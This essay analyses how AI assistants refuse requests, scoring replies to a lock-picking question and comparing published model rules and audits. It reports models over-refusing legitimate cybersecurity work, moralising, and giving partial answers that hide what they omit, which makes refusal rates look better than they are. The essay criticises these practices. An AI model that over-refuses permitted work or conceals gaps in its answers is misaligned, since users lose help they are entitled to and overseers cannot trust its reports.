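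Some of the users' suggestions do better on one dimension but worse on another. One user liked that the companion app Replika says it is still learning how to talk about a topic, which puts the blame on the system. That wording spares the user's feelings, but if the real cause is a company rule, the reason is false, and a false reason scores 3 for lack of recourse. An assistant could say "This is a limit on what I'm allowed to discuss, and you haven't done anything wrong", which spares the user's feelings without giving a false reason.

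In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) use attachment theory to explain why a sudden refusal might do harm. They argue that people who confide in a chatbot can come to feel safe with it, so when it abruptly breaks off they feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help. They compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids. They offer little evidence, citing a single anonymous post from a user of the Chinese platform RedNote and no experiment, and they call their proposed remedy a hypothesis.

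Ni and Yang's remedy is a refusal in stages. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis, acknowledges what the person feels, says which rule applies, offers two to four safe options, and takes responsibility for the limit. This takes far longer to read than "I can't help with that", so it scores worse on attention cost. Ni and Yang in effect assume that the extra text is useful to someone in distress. They may well be right, but the same text could be maddening elsewhere. One of their sample lines begins "I can tell this matters to you. Let's slow down for a moment", which someone locked out in the rain would not want to read.

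### Professionals and emergencies

Professionals often need less from a reply. A locksmith who asks about an unfamiliar lock may already know the technique and want only the list of tools, so the partial answers withhold little. But the score may overstate how useful the explained refusal is to a professional. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that language models refused 43.8% of requests from cybersecurity defenders for help with making systems harder to break into, and 34.3% of their requests for help with analysing malware. The models refused more often when users said they were authorised to do the work.

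If an assistant says it can't tell whether the lock is yours, then refuses more firmly when you say it is, the reason it gave was false. The score for lack of recourse then rises from 0 to 3, and the explained refusal ties with the bare refusal. Campbell and colleagues add that autonomous defensive agents can't rephrase a request after a refusal, so even a true reason might not help them.

For a hobbyist, the redirection's score for help withheld rises from 2 to 3. The explained refusal then dominates the redirection, although neither dominated the other for the locked-out user.

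Now suppose a parent is locked out with a toddler inside and a pan on the stove. A locksmith who arrives in forty minutes is no help, so redirecting the parent to one withholds as much as a bare refusal. An offer to call the fire brigade would withhold much less, and might be better than the steps for picking the lock, which a beginner could easily fail to follow in time. The undisclosed partial answer becomes the worst of the nine, because the parent may spend several minutes looking for tools before noticing that the instructions are missing. After a bare refusal, they would at least turn to someone else at once.

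The order of the text also starts to matter in an emergency. A caveat about the landlord delays the parent if it comes before the steps. If it comes after them, the parent can open the door before reading it.

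## Writing the order into an assistant's rules and checking the result

A developer can't choose each reply by hand, so it has to put the order into the rules it trains the assistant to follow. OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules as the Model Spec, a document of principles illustrated with good and bad replies. Many of the examples compare several replies to the same request, and together they imply an order, though the Model Spec doesn't rank every kind of reply.

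### The order in OpenAI's examples

These examples come from the version of 27 October 2025:

| Request | Reply OpenAI wants | Replies OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The distance to the sun in miles, when the assistant may use only metric units | "I can't answer in miles", then the distance in kilometres | A bare refusal, or kilometres with no comment |
| How to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim | A refusal that offers help with an appeal | A bare refusal |
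| A business plan for a tobacco company | The plan | Ethical questions to consider before the plan |
| Racist jokes | A short refusal, then some harmless jokes | A refusal with a reminder to treat everyone with kindness |
| The volume of a bomb the user wants to build | A one-sentence refusal | A refusal followed by the formula for a sphere |

The distance in kilometres is close to a partial answer, and OpenAI wants the assistant to disclose that it isn't quite what the user asked for. OpenAI rejects both the bare refusal and the undisclosed version. The scores for the lock replies give the same result, since the disclosed partial answer dominates the other two.

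OpenAI calls its general approach "Safe Complete". If a full answer would contain something prohibited, the assistant should briefly explain why it can't give one, then help as far as it safely can. If the user states an illicit purpose, it should simply refuse. In either case, it should not be preachy. OpenAI accepts "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" but considers "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" judgemental.

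The bomb example shows that OpenAI sometimes refuses for reasons other than preventing harm. The formula for a sphere is in any maths textbook, and OpenAI lets the assistant give it to someone who asks about a spherical bomb without saying they want to build one. It objects to helping the first user, who does say so, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. A developer that wants to avoid such endorsement will accept refusals that it couldn't justify by harm prevention alone, so it should state this aim openly.

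### Two explicit rankings

The Model Spec contains two rankings that bear on refusals, neither of them by restrictiveness. One covers conflicts between honesty and secrecy and lists the outcomes from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission (an outright falsehood) and revealing confidential information. OpenAI defines a lie of omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The undisclosed partial answer to the lock question probably qualifies, which would put it below a bare refusal, whereas a ranking by help withheld puts it above one.

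OpenAI makes an exception when the refusal itself would reveal the secret. In its example, someone describes mixing three chemicals in a certain order and asks if the procedure has any known use, hoping to confirm that it makes a weapon. "I can't help with that" would confirm it, so OpenAI wants the assistant to reply that it isn't aware of any. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare. Refusing to explain lock-picking reveals no secret, so the exception wouldn't justify hiding that the assistant left something out.

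The other ranking concerns uncertainty. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does, which is nearly the same as the test for a useful caveat.

### When the rules require a disclaimer

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to avoid excessive disclaimers, repeated apologies and reminders that it is an AI, because they waste time and users may find them condescending. But OpenAI also requires a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions, and in dangerous situations the assistant should acknowledge that it lacks expertise. The rule against excessive disclaimers is at the lowest of the Model Spec's five levels of authority, so the required disclaimers take precedence if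 they conflict with it.

Two of the examples show how hard it is to tell acceptable caution from too much caution. In one, a user on a video call holds up a chainsaw and asks how to use it. OpenAI approves of a reply that assumes the user is a beginner, recommends professional guidance and explains nothing about chainsaws. In the other, a user asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, and OpenAI rejects a reply with almost the same recommendation because it "refuses to be helpful". Chainsaws are more dangerous than kitchen knives, which may justify the difference, but the user with the chainsaw may well start cutting anyway, without any help.

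### From one-sentence refusals to safe completions

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, under which a refusal should typically be one sentence, with a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't comply. By October 2025, OpenAI preferred that the assistant give an explanation and whatever help was safe.

The new default reflects a change in training that Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the request. This works badly for a question about locks, because a burglar and a homeowner can ask it in the same words. Safe-completion training is based on the reply instead. It penalises replies that break the safety policy, with heavier penalties for more serious breaches. It rewards safe replies for being helpful, whether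 they do what the user asked or decline informatively and suggest a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues report that this made models safer and more helpful, with the clearest safety gains on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The remaining failures were also less severe. These are a developer's results for its own models. Training for safety and helpfulness also doesn't directly reward an assistant for admitting that an answer is incomplete. A model could meet both goals with a safe, useful answer that only looks complete, so a developer who trains this way should separately check whether the model discloses what it leaves out.

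OpenAI has kept revising the rules. It announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists an August update with a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The version of 29 October 2026 made a larger change, reorganising the rules around five values, including honesty and respect for people's autonomy. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that the form of a reply should depend on each user's preferences, language and culture.

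thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. That matters for a ranking, because the 2025 examples are most informative where they separate two replies that both seem acceptable. Leaving style to the user's preferences also doesn't settle how the assistant should refuse someone it knows nothing about.

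### How Anthropic's rules compare

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two companies want much the same from a refusal. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to add unnecessary warnings, moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, or assume bad intentions without reason. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so, and it shouldn't pass off a deliberately weakened result as its best effort.

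Anthropic and OpenAI differ on giving reasons and substitutes. Claude doesn't always have to say why it is declining, whereas an OpenAI safe completion begins with an explanation. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to substitute a different task unless the user asks for one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an explicit story about two people on a train, and the assistant says it can't write one, then writes a tamer version without asking first. That saves time for users who would have accepted the substitute, but gives everyone else a story they didn't want. Offering the tamer version instead would take one sentence and let the user decide.

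Neither company ranks the whole range of replies from least to most restrictive. When Ahmed and colleagues looked for comparable rules in 2025, few other companies had published any. They used documents from three developers. Google's was a set of 23 rules from 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot.

### A procedure for choosing a reply

A developer can use a partial order without turning it into a complete list:

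1. Discard every reply that doesn't meet the safety aim.
2. Discard every reply that another remaining reply dominates.
3. If several are left, choose by the user's stated preference, or by a published default if they haven't stated one.
4. Remove additions that do no work, and put back any caveat that could change what the user does.
5. Say what the reply leaves out.

The first two steps apply the necessity test from human rights law to a fixed list of replies. The developer should write down the safety aim before looking at the list. Otherwise, the developer could change the aim to justify a stricter reply, as Dawson feared.

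If the developer decides that lock-picking guides are so easy to find that withholding instructions prevents no harm, all nine replies to the lock question pass the first step, and the full answer dominates the other eight. The answer with the caveat about the landlord is among those eight only because the scores include a caveat's drawbacks but not its benefits. The fourth step restores it if enough of the people asking are likely to rent.

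Suppose the developer decides that the assistant shouldn't give the steps to anyone who might be a burglar. The three full answers then fail. The explained refusal is harder to judge, because it scored 0 for lack of recourse on the assumption that the assistant would give the steps to anyone who said the lock was theirs, and a burglar can say that too. The refusal delays a burglar by only a few seconds if the assistant believes everyone, but if it believes no one, the reason it gave was misleading.

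OpenAI avoids this problem by telling the assistant never to ask about users' intentions to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the assistant should normally give one. A developer who still wants to withhold the steps should have the assistant give the real reason, that it can't check who owns the lock. The user can't do anything about that, so the score for lack of recourse rises from 0 to 1.

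If the list of tools is safe to give, the disclosed partial answer now dominates every remaining reply except the explained refusal, which gives less help but a better reason. The developer can combine the two by having the assistant list the tools and add, "I've left out how to use them because I can't check whose lock it is, but I can help you find a locksmith."

| Reply | Help withheld | Lack of recourse | Other four dimensions |
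|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed partial answer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Explained refusal, with the real reason | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both combined | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The combined reply dominates both of the others and is also what OpenAI would call a safe completion. In many other pairs where neither reply wins, each reply probably also lacks a sentence that the other has.

The assistant still has to choose when a reply can improve on one dimension only by getting worse on another. For example, if the true reason takes a paragraph to explain, the user has to spend time reading it to get recourse. A user who has asked for short replies should get a one-sentence version, and everyone else should get the published default.

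The result changes again if the user says that their neighbour is on holiday and they want her television. The tools or a locksmith might help them get in, so every reply that offers either fails the first step. That leaves the bare refusal, the explained refusal and the refusal with a lecture. The explained refusal, "I can't help you get into someone else's home", does better than the other two because it gives the reason by repeating what the user said and doesn't comment on their character.

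### Checking models against published rules

A model may break the rules its developer publishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them. OpenAI released its own tests with that post and reported broad improvement across its models, though a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by newer rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models didn't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Spec.

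Ahmed and colleagues ran an outside check on 16 models from six developers. For each of 118 rules in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Sparrow documents, a language model invented situations that would test the rule and wrote prompts for them. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule, 2,360 in all, sent them to the 16 models, and had other models judge whether each reply followed the rule.

Their main measure was how often each developer's model followed that developer's rules, according to the developer's own judge. Anthropic scored about 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. These scores don't estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad replies.

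Most models did poorly on the rule about how to refuse, and OpenAI's did best. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules better overall, but many of their refusals were long and included remarks that could seem judgemental. The newest models tested from the two companies were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rule still asked for a one-sentence refusal. A refusal that gave a polite reason and two useful alternatives would therefore have failed for its length, though OpenAI's later rule encourages such replies.

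The comparison between the companies is also out of date. In Li and colleagues' more recent test, GPT-5.3 criticised requests far more often than GPT-4o did. OpenAI's rule against preachy refusals was in force throughout, at least until the October 2026 update, so the rule alone evidently didn't stop its models from becoming more critical.

An automated judge can also take a rule too literally. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm calls for generic advice and an admission that the assistant lacks training. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the judges marked models as failing when they explained how to do CPR, although CPR could have saved the person's life. A developer who trained a model on those judgments would teach it to withhold emergency instructions.

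### Auditing how restrictive the replies are

An audit of restrictiveness should test the chatbot people use, not just the underlying model. The requests should include harmless ones, ambiguous ones such as the lock question, and some with a stated bad purpose. An auditor who tests only harmful requests won't learn how the assistant treats people who make harmless or ambiguous ones.

For each reply, the auditor records the action and, separately, every addition, even in full answers. If a language model does the coding, people should check the additions in particular, because one of Li and colleagues' judges missed most of the moral suggestions. An audit that relied on such a judge could report a large improvement only because the judge missed the moralising.

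The auditor should then count the words the user didn't ask for, note whether they come before or after the answer, and divide the count by the total number of words in the reply. Seventeen words about a landlord are roughly 5% of a reply that also has 300 words of instructions, but half of one that has 17 words of instructions.

To find undisclosed gaps, an expert first compares each reply with a complete answer and lists what is missing. People who don't know the subject then read the reply and say what, if anything, they think is missing. The share of gaps they fail to notice measures how well the assistant conceals them. These readers should also see some complete answers, because people who suspect a trick will report gaps even where there are none.

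Finding no hidden gaps in a small sample proves little. If a fraction $p$ of replies contains one, the chance of finding none in $n$ randomly chosen replies is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.03$ and $n = 100$, this is about 5%. So an auditor who reads 100 replies and finds no hidden gaps can only be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%. If the assistant gives a million such replies a day, almost 30,000 of them could still have hidden gaps.

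### Improvements that exist only in the figures

A developer can reduce its assistant's refusal rate by replacing refusals with vague answers that don't disclose what they leave out. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, an assistant refuses 200 and leaves an undisclosed gap in 20. After retraining, it refuses only 50 but leaves undisclosed gaps in 170. The refusal rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, but 220 replies still omit something the user asked for, and far more of those omissions are undisclosed. The developer should always report the refusal rate together with the rate of undisclosed partial answers.

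Measuring user satisfaction won't reveal the problem. Satisfaction may even rise, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred vague partial answers to refusals. It is still worth measuring, because a coder can't tell how much an insult hurts a user.

If the audit counts only refusals and ignores caveats, a developer can turn a refusal into an answer with four warnings and record a clear success. That may well be better for the user, but the same training could add warnings to thousands of answers that never needed them. Measuring unrequested text in answers that were already complete before the change would show whether this has happened.

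The opposite mistake is to reward the assistant for every warning it drops. A reply that names a sedative without mentioning the risk of dependence then scores better than one that mentions the risk. To prevent this, the developer can keep a list of requests whose answers need a particular warning and rerun them after every change. A reply that omits the required warning should count as withholding help, even if it is shorter.
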